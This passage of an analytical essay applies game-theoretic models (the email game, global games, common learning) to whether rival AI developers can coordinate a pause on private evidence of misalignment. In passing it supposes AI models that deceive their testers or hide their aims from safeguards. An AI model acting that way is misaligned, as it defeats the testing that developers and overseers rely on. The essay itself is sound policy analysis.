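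That reassurance doesn't carry over well to an AI race, because a developer that intends to race gains from its rival's restraint, whereas someone who stays at home gains nothing from the other's trip to the cinema. At a danger of 15%, racing alone is worth −0.50 to a developer and racing together −1.35. An unexpected "OK" might therefore come from a developer that intends to race and wants its rival to stop.

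Commitment also removes the problem. Suppose that, before the tests, A commits to hold back if it finds the danger, and B commits to hold back if it hears from A. A would regret this only when its warning went unconfirmed. When the danger is 15%, that happens 2% of the time, and racing would then be better for A by about 0.18. But the commitments still give A an average of −0.02, compared with −1.35 if both race. Without them, A's freedom to avoid a small loss in rare cases is enough to end restraint in all the others.

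The postal acceptance rule in contract law, which de Jaegher mentions, is a rule of this kind. A person who accepts an offer by letter is bound once they post it, whether or not the other party confirms receipt. The rule arose from a fear that each side would otherwise keep asking for another acknowledgement, and no contract would ever become valid.

### Delays, unequal channels and glimpses of the other side

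Coordination can also fail because the generals are unsure when a message arrives. Morris and Shin imagine that a message always arrives, either at once or a moment later, and that the generals have no synchronised clocks. Each second, a general attacking alone loses more than he would gain if both were attacking. Neither wants to begin while there is an even chance that the other hasn't begun, so each plans to start slightly later than would suit the other, and in the end neither attacks. The argument again holds only if the required confidence is above one half. If the losses and gains from restraint accrued day by day, it would apply to developers at a danger of 15% but not at 30%.

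A deadline removes this problem. In an example from *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023), one general learns around noon that conditions will be right for an attack at sundown. He sends an emissary to the other general, who is certain to receive him within one to two hours. Each general needs an hour to prepare. The first can start when he sends the emissary and the second when the emissary arrives, so both will be ready in time even though they never learn anything at the same instant. Gonczarowski and Moses propose a broader definition of common knowledge that covers such cases, but they note that the email game is different because the message may never arrive.

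For AI developers, then, the effect of an uncertain delay depends on what restraint requires. If it means not starting a large training run on an agreed date, a warning that is sure to arrive before that date can sustain restraint even if its exact arrival time is uncertain. If it means slowing down as soon as the warning arrives, and a developer loses a lot each day it slows down alone, even small delays can undermine restraint.

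Rubinstein's game also assumes that both sides' messages are equally likely to get lost. Dimitri's *Efficiency and equilibrium in the electronic mail game; the general case* (2004) drops this assumption. De Jaegher's *"Need to Know" Versus "Spread the Word"* (2008) explains Dimitri's result by noting that a player with the more reliable channel can attribute silence to the other's less reliable one. If A's messages fail 1% of the time and B's fail 5% of the time, A can be 83% confident that an unconfirmed warning arrived, which is enough to sustain restraint when the danger is 15%. With loss rates this small, restraint can survive at that level of danger whenever one side's messages fail at least about 1.7 times as often as the other's, whichever side has the worse channel.

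Observing the rival directly can also help. In *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2015) give each player a second, imperfect signal of how many messages the other has received. For example, one general might see from a distance that somebody has entered the other's camp, without being sure it was his own messenger. If these signals are accurate enough, the players can coordinate again, though there is still an equilibrium in which both always play safe.

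Suppose A gets one independent indication of whether its warning reached B. If the danger is 15%, that indication would need to be right only about 63% of the time to sustain mutual restraint. A could then hold back if the indication was positive or a confirmation arrived, and B could hold back if it received the warning. A remark from a former employee of B might be that reliable.

### More than two developers

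A real pause would probably require several companies to take part, and private meetings among some of them may not be enough. Stephen Morris's *Faulty Communication* (2002) extends the email game to larger groups that meet publicly but never all together, and coordination still fails. In the version De Jaegher (2008) describes, joint action benefits the players only if a minimum number take part, and each meeting includes fewer than that number. At later meetings, players confirm what was heard at earlier ones, until a meeting fails to take place. If the loss from acting with too few others is large enough, nobody ever acts.

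That result depends on who can talk to whom. In *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game*, De Jaegher (2015) lets every player message every other, so the same news can arrive by several routes. If the players are willing to act on news from any of several routes, longer communication can make joint action more likely, because one lost message no longer cuts off the only route. In *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* (2012), Coles and Shorrer find that players may also be able to coordinate if their messages tend to succeed or fail together.

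More players also create new ways for coordination to fail. De Jaegher (2008) describes "pseudo-experts", players who have no information of their own but whose message everyone else waits for, only because everyone expects the others to wait for it. Four laboratories could each have good evidence of danger and still do nothing until a fifth, which had found no evidence itself, passed on the news.

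### How much of this resembles contact between laboratories?

The automatic, unlimited exchange of confirmations is the least realistic part of the email game. The heads of two companies can talk on the telephone and agree that one warning will be enough. Most people would also stop following the chain of reasoning long before the hundredth step. Morris and Shin themselves call the protocol behind the unravelling "artificial and foolish".

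Failures are more likely inside the companies. A safety researcher at A may warn a counterpart at B who can't persuade the people who decide what B trains. A warning that stops there has the same effect on B's choice as a lost one, so the loss rate might be far above 1%. At a danger of 15%, a single warning with no reply supports restraint only if it has at least a 63% chance of reaching the people who decide. If the chance were 60%, A would race.

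A confirmation would then be valuable. Suppose the warning has a 60% chance of reaching B's leadership, and a reply has a 90% chance of reaching A's. B can hold back once it receives the warning, because it is 90% confident that A will get the reply, and A can hold back once the reply arrives. Both would show restraint 54% of the time instead of never. The lesson of the email game is therefore that the two sides should settle in advance which confirmation is the last, not that they should avoid confirmations.

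Confidential contact could make that harder. Each company's board or lawyers might want one more assurance before approving a costly pause, so the companies would be choosing to recreate the long chain of confirmations. It is also difficult to bind either side to a private understanding, and secrecy cuts off outside information that could help. A mediator who informed both sides would remove the need to exchange confirmations, provided each side knew that the other had heard.

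But developers can't always choose how information reaches them. Morris and Shin note that Carlsson and van Damme (1993) obtained the same unravelling without any messages, in a game where each player makes its own slightly inaccurate observation of the payoffs.

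## Global games: how slightly different private estimates favour racing

The unravelling without messages happens in what Carlsson and van Damme call a global game (*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, 1993). Chance picks the payoffs from a wide range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, as the errors shrink towards zero, reasoning about what a sensible rival could do leaves each player with only the risk-dominant action.

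Morris and Shin's survey *Global Games* (2000) applies the method to bank runs, currency crises and the pricing of debt. In international relations, Acharya and Ramsay's *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013) uses a formal model to show that in some situations states fail to cooperate even when their misperceptions are minor. None of these works is about AI, so the figures below come from applying the method to the running example.

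Suppose A and B each test their newest system and arrive at an estimate of the danger, d. Each estimate equals the true danger plus an error that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and +1 percentage points. The two errors are independent, and before the tests neither developer had reason to think one level of danger more likely than another. Both developers know how accurate the tests are, but neither sees the other's result. If A's estimate is 15%, A knows that the danger is between 14% and 16% and that B's estimate is between 13% and 17%.

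### Working up from 10%

A developer whose estimate is below 10% races whatever its rival does. That much was true before, and B knows it about A.

Now suppose A's estimate is 10.5%. A would hold back if it were sure that B would, but there is a 28% chance that B's estimate is below 10%, in which case B certainly races. A can be at most 72% confident of B's restraint and would need about 95% to hold back, so it races. If A's estimate is 11.5%, there is only a 3% chance that B's is below 10%. A can then be up to 97% confident and needs 86%, so holding back might still be reasonable. The break-even estimate is about 11%, and a developer with a lower one should race even on the most hopeful assumption about its rival.

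B can work this out too, so it knows that A races at any estimate below 11%, not just below 10%. Repeating the calculation with the new figure raises the break-even point to 11.8%, and further rounds raise it to 12.5% and then 13.0%. The steps get smaller but continue until the break-even point reaches 17.9%. With smaller errors, the steps are shorter and more numerous, and the end point moves up towards 2/11 (about 18.2%), the level at which restraint becomes risk-dominant.

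Two developers with estimates of exactly 15% therefore both race. Each is certain that the danger is at least 14%, that both would be better off if both held back, and that neither would gain by breaking a joint pause. Each also knows that the other's estimate is at least 13%, so each knows that the other knows most of this. But A can't rule out that B's estimate is 13%. If it were, B couldn't rule out that A's was 11%, and a developer at 11% couldn't rule out a rival at 9%, which would race whatever the other did. Reducing the maximum error from one point to a tenth of a point lengthens this chain from three links to 26, but both developers still race.

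If the errors are exactly zero and both sides know it, the chain never starts, and joint restraint at 15% is an equilibrium again. The email game has the same discontinuity. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) attributes the discontinuity to higher-order uncertainty, which can prevent coordination even when everyone has very precise information about the facts.

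### Why the cutoff gives even odds

The process stops near 18% because a developer right at the cutoff believes its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. Suppose both developers race below some cutoff and hold back above it, and A's estimate falls exactly on it. B will hold back only if its estimate is higher than A's. Each estimate is the same true danger plus an error, so B's is higher only if B's error is higher. A cannot infer from its estimate whether its own error was high or low, because every level of danger was equally likely to begin with. The two errors come from the same distribution, so the chance that B's is higher is one half.

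That is true wherever the cutoff is. If the cutoff were 14%, a developer whose estimate was exactly 14% would be 50% confident that the other would hold back, but would need to be 68% confident to hold back itself. It would race, so 14% couldn't be the cutoff. A developer with 50% confidence is indifferent only when its estimate is about 18%. In the email game, a sender whose message was unconfirmed was also almost exactly 50% confident, which is why players choose the risk-dominant action in both games.

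The 17.9% cutoff is slightly lower than 18.2% because A's restraint is worth something when B's estimate is higher, and a higher estimate from B is a sign that the danger is a little greater than A thought. Larger errors lower the cutoff further, but not by much. If errors could be as large as five points, the cutoff would be 16.8%.

The assumption that all levels of danger were equally likely beforehand also matters less than it might seem. Morris and Shin prove that as the private errors shrink, the shape of the developers' earlier beliefs stops mattering. (It matters a great deal if they also share accurate public information, which is why public verification of the danger gets separate treatment later.)

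Morris and Shin point out that a much simpler rule gives the same answer as the 26 rounds of elimination, which nobody would expect executives to work through. A player estimates the danger, assumes that the rival is equally likely to race or hold back, and picks the better action. Players can follow this rule, and so behave as the theory predicts, without having heard of higher-order beliefs. A board that has no idea what its rival will do, and decides on that basis, will race if it estimates the danger at 15% and hold back if it estimates 20%.

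The argument also doesn't depend on real safety tests measuring a probability to within one point. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025) remark in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* that much of the literature openly treats shared starting beliefs and private signals as mostly an indirect way to introduce uncertainty about what other people will do.

The survey's worked example has the same gap between what is best for everyone and what happens. Two players each decide whether to invest in a joint project. Both are better off if both invest whenever the project's value is above 0, but with small private errors in their estimates, they invest only when it is above one half. For A and B, the corresponding levels are 10% and 18%. Morris and Shin describe this as a benchmark for what happens without other considerations, and add that repeated play or other institutions will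 often let players do better.

### What restraint needs above 18%

So far the elimination has only ruled restraint out. It has not established that developers with estimates of 25% or 40% hold back.

The running example leaves that open. At any danger short of certainty, a developer does better to race if its rival races, so both racing at every level of danger remains an equilibrium. The elimination can rule this out only if it can start from a high level of danger at which a developer would hold back even if it were sure the rival would race. Carlsson and van Damme assume that each action is dominant in some of the possible games, and Morris and Shin call this assumption "limit dominance".

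A plausible variant of the example supplies it. In this variant, the loser's AI is a quarter as likely as the winner's to cause a catastrophe, and each developer holds back above 44% whatever the other does. The elimination can now run downwards as well. A developer with an estimate of 43% knows there is a small chance that its rival's estimate is above 44%, in which case the rival is certain to hold back. That chance is enough to make holding back the better choice, because when the danger is this high, racing against a restrained rival is so much worse than holding back. The first round lowers the upper limit to just under 43%, and later rounds lower it further until it meets the limit rising from 10%.

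They meet at about 15.5% rather than 18%, because the added danger makes racing less attractive at every level. Developers with estimates above 15.5% hold back, and those with lower estimates race. The two developers in the running example still race, though their estimates of 15% are only just below the threshold.

The loser's AI doesn't have to be very dangerous for this to work. If it is slightly more than a ninth as dangerous as the winner's, restraint is dominant at some level of danger short of certainty, and the cutoff is just under 17%. The argument requires only that such a level exists. Carlsson and van Damme's *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993) describes such extreme cases as having a "remote influence" on all the cases in between. A developer that estimates the danger at 20% will probably never see evidence that it is 90%, yet how it would respond to such evidence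 affects whether its rival can count on it now. If company leaders have persuaded each other that they would race whatever the evidence, the theory no longer predicts restraint at any level of danger.

### When one side is more worried than the other

A and B have so far had identical payoffs. The general result for two players also covers cases where their payoffs differ, and it then depends on both players' payoffs together. For example, in the stag hunt between two states in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, conflict is risk-dominant when the sum of the states' hostility levels is high enough.

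Racing is risk-dominant for two AI developers when the levels of confidence they each need that the other will hold back add up to more than 100%. Suppose A thinks a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, B thinks it is 99 times as bad, and each knows the other's view. At a danger of 15%, A needs 63% confidence and B needs only 6%. The sum is 69%, so restraint is risk-dominant for this pair, although two developers like A would race. Restraint becomes risk-dominant for A and B at a danger of 10.8%, only slightly above the level at which A starts to prefer joint restraint.

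B holds back at some estimates of the danger even though it thinks A will probably race, so A can put the chance that B holds back well above 50%. One very worried developer can thus make restraint reasonable for a moderately worried one. But A has to know how worried B is about a catastrophe, and B has to know that A knows, so a developer that keeps its fears to itself loses this benefit.

### Five developers

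In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, Carlsson and van Damme extend the elimination argument to any number of players. By the same reasoning as before, a player at the cutoff cannot tell from its own estimate where it ranks among the others. With five players, it is therefore equally likely that 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the others have estimates on the cooperative side of its own. If a stag hunt succeeds only when all five hunters take part, each will join only if a hare is worth less than a fifth of a share of the stag.

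Suppose that restraint averts the catastrophe only if all five developers hold back, and that the payoffs are otherwise the same as in the running example. A developer at the cutoff thinks there is a one-in-five chance that all four rivals have higher estimates. It is indifferent between racing and holding back when 9d/5 equals 1 − d, which gives d = 5/14, or about 36%. With n developers the cutoff is n/(n + 9), or 25% for three developers and 53% for ten. Elimination rules out restraint below these cutoffs. As before, restraint above them also depends on there being some level of danger high enough to make a developer stop alone.

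This calculation assumes that once any rival races, joining in is worth 1 − d to A, however many are already racing. That assumption comes from the two-developer game and doesn't really fit five. If four rivals are racing, A would have only one chance in five of winning, so joining should be worth less. If every racer is instead equally likely to win and each loser gets −1, the cutoff at which all five would switch is about 28%. That is lower than 36% but still ten points higher than for two developers. The 28% and 36% figures both assume that more racers do not make the winner's AI more dangerous. If racers cut corners to keep up with each other, d would rise.

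*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also concludes that adding laboratories makes each one race harder. In its model, laboratories choose how fast to go and have no private evidence. The result holds provided that the industry's total hazard, for a given split of effort between research and other work, does not depend on the number of laboratories.

The figure for five developers is less certain than the one for two. With two players, several theories of how people choose between equilibria give the same answer, but Carlsson and van Damme show that their answers differ with more players. For the simpler five-developer game, Harsanyi and Selten's original definition of risk dominance puts the threshold at about 29%. A rule by Güth and Kalkofen, in which each player imagines that every other player tosses a coin, puts it at 64%. Carlsson and van Damme prefer their own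 approach because it derives the players' beliefs from how they get their information, whereas the other theories assume a particular way of thinking.

Real developers also choose among many speeds, not just two actions. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that, with any number of players and actions, only one outcome remains as the errors shrink towards zero, as long as each player's incentive to take a higher action rises when the others take higher actions. But which outcome remains may depend on exactly how the errors are distributed, and nobody knows this for misalignment tests.

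### Other small doubts select other outcomes

A more fundamental objection applies even to two developers. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) argue in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* that the risk-dominant outcome comes from the particular kind of doubt that Carlsson and van Damme introduced. A different but equally small doubt can lead to the other equilibrium.

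They illustrate this with two email games, which are easy to adapt to A and B. In the version of the example where the loser's AI is a quarter as dangerous, the required confidence at a danger of 15% is 53%. Half of all messages get lost, so a developer whose last message is unconfirmed thinks there is a two-in-three chance it never arrived.

One is the email game as before, in which the danger is at first equally likely to be 5% or 15%. A developer that hears nothing races, and so does every developer further up the chain.

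In the other game, the two possible levels are 15% and 50%, and the message goes out if the danger is only 15%. At 50%, A holds back whatever B does. A developer that hears nothing thinks the danger is probably 50%, so it holds back. If A has found a danger of 15% and its message is unconfirmed, it thinks there is a two-in-three chance that B has heard nothing and is holding back. That is more than the 53% A needs to prefer restraint, so it holds back too. As before, the same reasoning applies at each further step in the chain, but in this game it leads both developers to hold back.

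After fifty confirmations, the developers have almost the same beliefs in both games. Each knows that the danger is 15% and that the other knows it, and their beliefs match across the two games for dozens of further levels. Yet they race in one game and hold back in the other, because of a possibility that both sides have already ruled out. Weinstein and Yildiz prove a similar general result. If each action is dominant in some conceivable situation, an arbitrarily small change in beliefs can make any action that survives the elimination of unreasonable choices the only one that survives.

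One reply is that the second game isn't close to one where the danger is known to be 15%, since the players initially think 50% just as likely. Kajii and Morris (1997) measure closeness by what the players thought before they got any information. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that on this measure a nearby game can select the risk-dominant action but not the other one. They answer that many real situations have no agreed starting point. People already hold certain beliefs, and anyone modelling them has to invent how they came to hold them.

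AI developers seem closer to the case Weinstein and Yildiz have in mind, because there is no agreed list of the results that a misalignment test might have produced, with a probability for each. Slight private uncertainty therefore need not lead to racing between 10% and 18%. Predicting it also requires knowing something about what each developer thinks of the other.

A player's rank belief is the probability it gives to its own estimate being higher than its rival's. In *Common belief foundations of global games*, Morris, Shin and Yildiz show that when the players are close to having common certainty of their rank beliefs, only one action remains reasonable, and they argue that this drives the selection results for global games. In *Crises*, Morris and Yildiz add that when errors are small, rank beliefs tend towards one half and everyone is certain of this. So the case for racing at 15%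 depends on each developer thinking there is an even chance that its rival is more worried than it is, and on both knowing that they think so.

### If each thinks the other is less worried

Companies have no obvious reason to think a rival's estimate of the danger is as likely to be higher than their own as lower. In *Investor Sentiments*, Izmalkov and Yildiz (2008) drop the assumption that players start from the same beliefs, and let each player form its own view of how the other's information relates to its own. They use q for the probability a player assigns to its rival being more optimistic about the joint project. For A and B, the equivalent is the probability each assigns to its rival's estimate of the danger being higher, because a more worried rival is more likely to join in holding back.

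In the running example with very small errors, the cutoff becomes 1/(1 + 9q), where q is the probability each developer gives to the other being more worried. When q is 50%, the cutoff is 18%, as before. When q is 75%, it falls to 13%, and two developers who both estimate 15% can hold back. When q is 25%, it rises to 31%.

A very small disagreement is enough to move q this far. Suppose errors go up to one point and each developer thinks its own tests are accurate but its rival's come out half a point too low. Then q is 28%, and restraint is ruled out at every estimate below about 28%. If better tests halve the errors but the suspicion stays the same, the half point is larger relative to the errors. Each developer now sees only a one-in-eight chance that its rival is more worried, and the cutoff rises to 47%. More accurate private testing would therefore make restraint harder, unless it also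 persuaded each developer that its rival was reading the evidence the same way. Izmalkov and Yildiz note this effect in their own model, where small differences in belief matter more as uncertainty falls.

A company that sees itself as more careful than its rivals will have a q below one half, and every company in the industry could plausibly see itself that way. But Izmalkov and Yildiz interpret some laboratory results as a sign that people tend to be optimistic about their partners. Which attitude prevails among AI developers is an empirical question, and it is more useful to ask than how precise their tests are.

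Balbus and colleagues show that the condition on rank beliefs also works for very large groups of players who start with different beliefs. The theory is therefore still useful without shared starting beliefs, but its crucial assumption then concerns the players' rank beliefs, which one can ask them about.

### Evidence about one company's model

The elimination argument assumes that both developers are measuring the same danger, so the worse A's result, the worse B's is likely to be. But A tests its own model, and a flaw in how A trained that model may be weak evidence about B's. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compares models across providers and generations in simple games such as the stag hunt, suggests that models do differ between companies in ways that matter here, though its results are not direct evidence about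 misalignment.

If the two developers' private information is unrelated, the chain may not form. Carlsson and van Damme describe a variant of the stag hunt in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of coming across a hare. A hunter who sees no hare learns nothing about whether the others have seen one. The hunters can still cooperate if the chance that nobody else has been tempted away is high enough. Similarly, suppose A and B both know the danger is 15%, and each has an independent chance of getting a private reason to race regardless, such as an investor's deadline. Restraint remains an equilibrium if that chance is at most 37%. With five developers who must all hold back, the limit is 11% each.

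Bad news about one's own model also changes the payoffs. Suppose A estimates the danger from its own AI at 30% and the danger from B's at 5%. If B races and A joins in, A has an even chance of replacing a fairly safe winner with a much more dangerous one. A does better to hold back whether or not B races, and this holds whenever A puts its own AI's danger above 24%. Tan's saviour premium is negative in this case.

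Private evidence can therefore support restraint better than shared evidence. If B has made the same discovery about its own model and also thinks A's danger is 5%, both hold back, even though neither knows what the other has found. If they then share their results, each learns that the other's model is as dangerous as its own. Each would then race if it expected the other to race, because stopping alone would no longer prevent a dangerous AI from winning. Joint restraint would still be an equilibrium, and at 30% it would be risk-dominant, but it would now depend on trust.

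Independence gives only partial protection, though. *Arms Races and Negotiations* considers two states that would each rather avoid an arms race but will arm if they expect the other to. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other will arm whatever happens. In that model, however small the chance, the only equilibrium is an arms race. The hunters escaped this outcome because each had either seen a hare or not, with nothing in between. If states vary by degrees in how keen they are to arm, those that would arm whatever happens frighten the slightly less keen into arming, which gives the next keenest a reason to arm as well. AI companies probably also vary by degrees, in their finances and in their leaders' appetite for risk.

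Most evidence of misalignment is probably partly specific to one developer and partly relevant to its rivals. Rival laboratories train their models by broadly similar methods, so a developer that catches its model deceiving its testers learns something about both its own training and the shared methods. Only the evidence about shared methods gives it grounds to guess what its rival has found and can start the chain of doubt about a common danger.

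## Whether accumulating private evidence becomes common knowledge

In the examples so far, each developer learns something once and then chooses, but real developers keep testing. If A keeps finding evidence of the same danger, A should grow more confident that B is finding it too, and that B has reached the same view of A. Each side's doubt about the other might then fade without a treaty or inspection, and the failures in the email game and the global game would be only temporary. A theorem supports this hope, but it depends on conditions that AI developers may not meet.

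### How much agreement restraint needs

Common q-belief, which is weaker than full common knowledge, is sufficient for A and B if q is high enough. It means that both sides believe a fact with probability at least q, both believe with probability at least q that they both believe it to that degree, and so on without end.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, showed that common q-belief can be established without checking the endless list of what each side believes about the other's beliefs. Call an event q-evident if, whenever it happens, both sides assign it probability at least q. A fact is common q-belief exactly when some q-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, both sides assign the fact probability at least q. An announcement at a meeting that both sides attend is q-evident with q close to 1.

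Suppose A and B both know that the danger is 15%, so each needs to be at least 63% confident that the other will hold back. Suppose also that a 63%-evident event has happened, meaning one that both sides consider at least 63% likely whenever it happens. Each can plan to hold back whenever it gives the event at least that probability. A then thinks it at least 63% likely that the event has happened, and if it has, B is holding back under the same plan. B can reason the same way about A, so neither has a reason to race.

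A developer that is still unsure of the danger needs a higher q. If it is 90% sure of the danger and 90% sure of its rival, it may be only 80% sure of both together. Morris gives the general lower bound as 2q − 1. When the danger is either 5% or 15%, common 83%-belief in the higher figure is always enough.

A short proof using evident events also shows that the email game never produces common q-belief in a danger of 15% for a q of one half or more, let alone 63%. Any event that implies this danger includes a case in which the fewest messages arrived. One developer can't distinguish that case from the case with one message fewer, which is outside the event and at least slightly more likely. That developer therefore gives the event a probability of at most 49.7%.

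At a danger of 30%, where 26% confidence is enough, the first warning sufficed. A similar result holds however the developers get their information. Morris reports a result by Kajii and Morris (1997) that, for any q below one half, a discovery that both sides are very likely to make is also very likely to become common q-belief. If A and B had a 95% chance of both discovering a danger of 30%, there would be at least a 92% chance of common 26%-belief in it. More evidence might help when q is above one half, where there is no such guarantee.

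### What repeated tests can do

In *Common Learning*, Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2008) consider two people who each receive a private signal every period about a fact that never changes. Their signals in the same period may be related, but given the fact, each period's signals are independent of earlier ones and come from the same distribution. They prove that if there are finitely many possible signals and each person eventually learns the fact, then for any q below 1, the fact also becomes common q-belief with a probability that approaches certainty. This is called common learning.

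In *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, players who repeat the exchange in Rubinstein's email game over and over commonly learn the state. For A and B, one repetition is enough to allow mutual restraint at a danger of 15%. Suppose A's computer sends a fresh warning a month after the first and begins a separate chain of confirmations. Unlike another confirmation, the second warning can arrive even if the first was lost. If A gets no reply to either warning, it thinks each had a 50.3% chance of being lost, which leaves a 25% chance that B received neither. A is therefore 75% confident that B knows, which is more than the 63% it needs. A can hold back whenever it finds the danger, and B can hold back if either warning arrives.

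Testing can have the same effect without contact between developers. Suppose the danger is either 5%, with an initial probability of 60%, or 15%, with an initial probability of 40%. Each test turns up a warning sign 40% of the time if the danger is 5% and 60% of the time if it is 15%. Each developer knows how many tests the other has run but sees only its own results, and the two sets of results are independent once the level of danger is fixed.

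Developers can learn a good deal about the danger before they can use that evidence to hold back. After 25 tests each, a developer that has seen 15 warning signs, the typical number if the danger is at the higher level of 15%, is 84% sure that it is at that level. Yet both developers race whatever they have found, because even one that was certain of the danger could be at most 59% confident that its rival had seen enough warning signs to hold back. After 50 tests each, both can hold back if each has seen at least 27 warning signs, and if the danger is 15%, both do so 71% of the time. After 100 tests each, both hold back 92% of the time at that level of danger.

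This also works when the two sides' results are related, though the reason is less obvious. Cripps and colleagues prove that a developer with an unusual run of results should expect its rival's results to be less unusual, and should expect the rival to think the developer's own results are less unusual still. Suppose that at a danger of 15%, B sees a warning sign in 75% of the tests in which A sees one, and in 37.5% of the others. If A has seen warning signs in only 52% of its tests, it should expect B to have seen them in about 57%, assuming that the danger is 15%. It should also expect B to think that A has seen them in about 59%. Each step brings the expected figure closer to the true rate of 60%. In a single email exchange, by contrast, each step of reasoning about what the other side believes leads back towards a developer that has heard nothing.

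This argument can fail when there are infinitely many possible signals. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives an example in which each player's signal is the number of messages received in that period. An exchange can begin in either state but begins less often in one, so each player eventually learns the state from how often exchanges begin. But a player who has seen any given number of messages thinks there is a fair chance that the other has seen at least as many, and that the other thinks the first may have seen more. Because the number of messages has no upper limit, this chain of beliefs never ends, and the players never commonly learn that they are in the state with fewer exchanges. This is probably not the main obstacle for AI developers, because their tests have a finite number of possible scores.

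### Is the danger a matter of degree?

The theorem is consistent with the global game because the two make different assumptions about which levels of danger are possible. Cripps and colleagues allow only finitely many levels, so enough tests will separate the true one from all the others. The global game allows every level in between, so however accurate the private tests become, the chain of slightly lower estimates still reaches 10%, and both developers still race at 15%.

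If the danger could instead be any whole percentage, the chain would eventually break, but the tests would have to distinguish 15% from 14%, not just from 5%. If the rate of warning signs rises steadily with the danger, a gap one tenth as wide takes roughly a hundred times as many tests to detect, or about 5,000 instead of 50.

The result therefore depends largely on whether misalignment is a yes-or-no matter. If developers agreed that a certain training method either does or doesn't produce systems that hide their aims, and that the danger is at least 15% if it does and at most 5% if it doesn't, the chain could not cross the gap between 5% and 15%. If systems hide their aims to varying degrees, and safeguards catch them with varying success, there is no such gap. The second case seems more likely, since current tests mostly measure rates of bad behaviour.

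### Messages that get in the way

Talking can also prevent the common learning that testing alone would have produced. *Communication, Timing, and Common Learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2010) shows that even one message that is certain to arrive can do this, if the recipient can't tell when the sender sent it.

Suppose B already knows that the danger is 15%. A has a 10% chance each week of finding this out. Until then, A puts the danger at 9% on average and races. If the two never communicate, B will be 65% confident after ten weeks that A has found out. From then on, both can hold back once A knows.

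Now suppose A tells B as soon as it finds out, and the message takes either one week or two, with equal probability. If A found out last week, it is only 50% sure that the message has arrived, so it races. If B received the message this week, it thinks there is a 47% chance that A found out last week and is racing. B can be at most 53% confident that A is holding back, so it races too. If A found out two weeks ago, there is a 50% chance that the message reached B only this week and B is racing, so A races. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so both developers would still be racing a year after the message arrived.

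Dating the message solves this. B then knows when A found out, and both know that the message must have arrived within two weeks. Steiner and Stewart prove more generally that dated messages preserve common learning if every message eventually arrives and the number of messages is limited. In their model, common learning also survives when the channel sometimes loses messages altogether, because after a long silence B concludes that A has probably found out and that the message got lost.

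### Pooling results on a line and on a grid

Developers could also share their test results instead of only announcing conclusions. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova and colleagues, August 2026) models people who share results only with those near them in a network. Each person starts with one result, which is right with probability p. Everyone then sees all the results within a certain distance and chooses whether to take a risky action. The action benefits a person only if the state is good and all their immediate neighbours take it too.

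A person on an endless line who sees everything up to 110 places away has 221 results, the same number as a person on a square grid who sees everything up to 10 steps away, so both know the state equally well. But if the required confidence is greater than p, people on the line never take the risky action, however far they can see. People on the grid can almost always coordinate when the state is good, provided they see far enough.

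The cause is the number of results that neighbours do not share. On the line, each person sees just one result that a given neighbour does not. Suppose p is 60% and the required confidence is 63%. Someone on the line could see only bad results and therefore play safe. The next person sees all but one of those results and thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the missing one is also bad. This person is therefore at most 60% confident in the neighbour, and plays safe too. The same reasoning applies to each person along the line in turn, up to and including people whose own results are all good.

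On the grid, each person sees 21 results that a given neighbour does not. One unseen result is hard to predict, but the share of favourable results among many is much easier to predict, and increasingly so as people see further. Rospuskova and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which people act only if they see enough favourable results in every sizeable region they could have in common with others. Someone who meets this test can be confident that their neighbours do too.

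If laboratories A and B shared 220 of their 221 results, they could avoid a chain of doubt by basing their decisions on those 220 and ignoring the rest, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they should share less. People on an endless line can't do this, because no result is visible to everyone. The proof that coordination fails also needs a path so long that the people at its two ends have no results in common. A few laboratories that passed on what they received would soon all have the same results. The line is a better model of a large industry in which each company confides only in its closest partners.

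### Do developers' tests meet the conditions?

Common learning requires that each side's tests can eventually identify the danger. Cripps (2024), in *Common Identification and Common Learning*, shows that if A can never distinguish two states, and B can never distinguish one of those from a third, then the most they can commonly learn is that the truth is one of the three.

Suppose the danger could be 5%, 15% or 20%, with initial odds of 9 to 6 to 4. A's tests detect only severe misalignment, so they reveal whether the danger is 20% but can't separate 5% from 15%. B's tests detect any misalignment but not how severe it is, so they can't separate 15% from 20%. If the danger is 20%, A learns this, and B learns that it is at least 15%. Both would prefer joint restraint. But B thinks there is a 60% chance that the danger is 15%, in which case A would estimate it at 9% on average and would race.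 B therefore races, and so does A. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, even though restraint is risk-dominant at 20%.

Developers must also know how their tests behave, which is harder than collecting results. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* describes an example by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2015) that can be restated for A and B. A is almost sure that tests show warning signs 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it isn't. B is almost sure that the figures are 60% and 40%. Each allows a tiny chance that the rates are different. Both then see the same endless series of results, 80% of which are warning signs. A concludes that AI is dangerous, but B concludes that the tests don't work as it thought and learns nothing about the danger. The two can disagree forever even though they see identical evidence, and rival laboratories see different evidence.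 Nobody yet knows how often a dangerous model would fail today's misalignment tests, so such disagreement seems likely.

The theorem also requires that signals in one period not depend on signals in earlier periods. *Common Learning with Intertemporal Dependence* shows that even very simple dependence can prevent common learning. In an early draft of *Common Learning*, Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2006) describe two people who exchange longer and longer chains of confirmations, one message at a time. Each period has only two possible signals, and both people learn the fact. But a message eventually gets lost, which leaves them far from common belief.

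This makes the 50 or 100 tests in the running example harder to get than they sound. A company can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon, but if the questions all miss the same problem, the answers may amount to little more than one independent test. The same is true of repeating the same tests every month.

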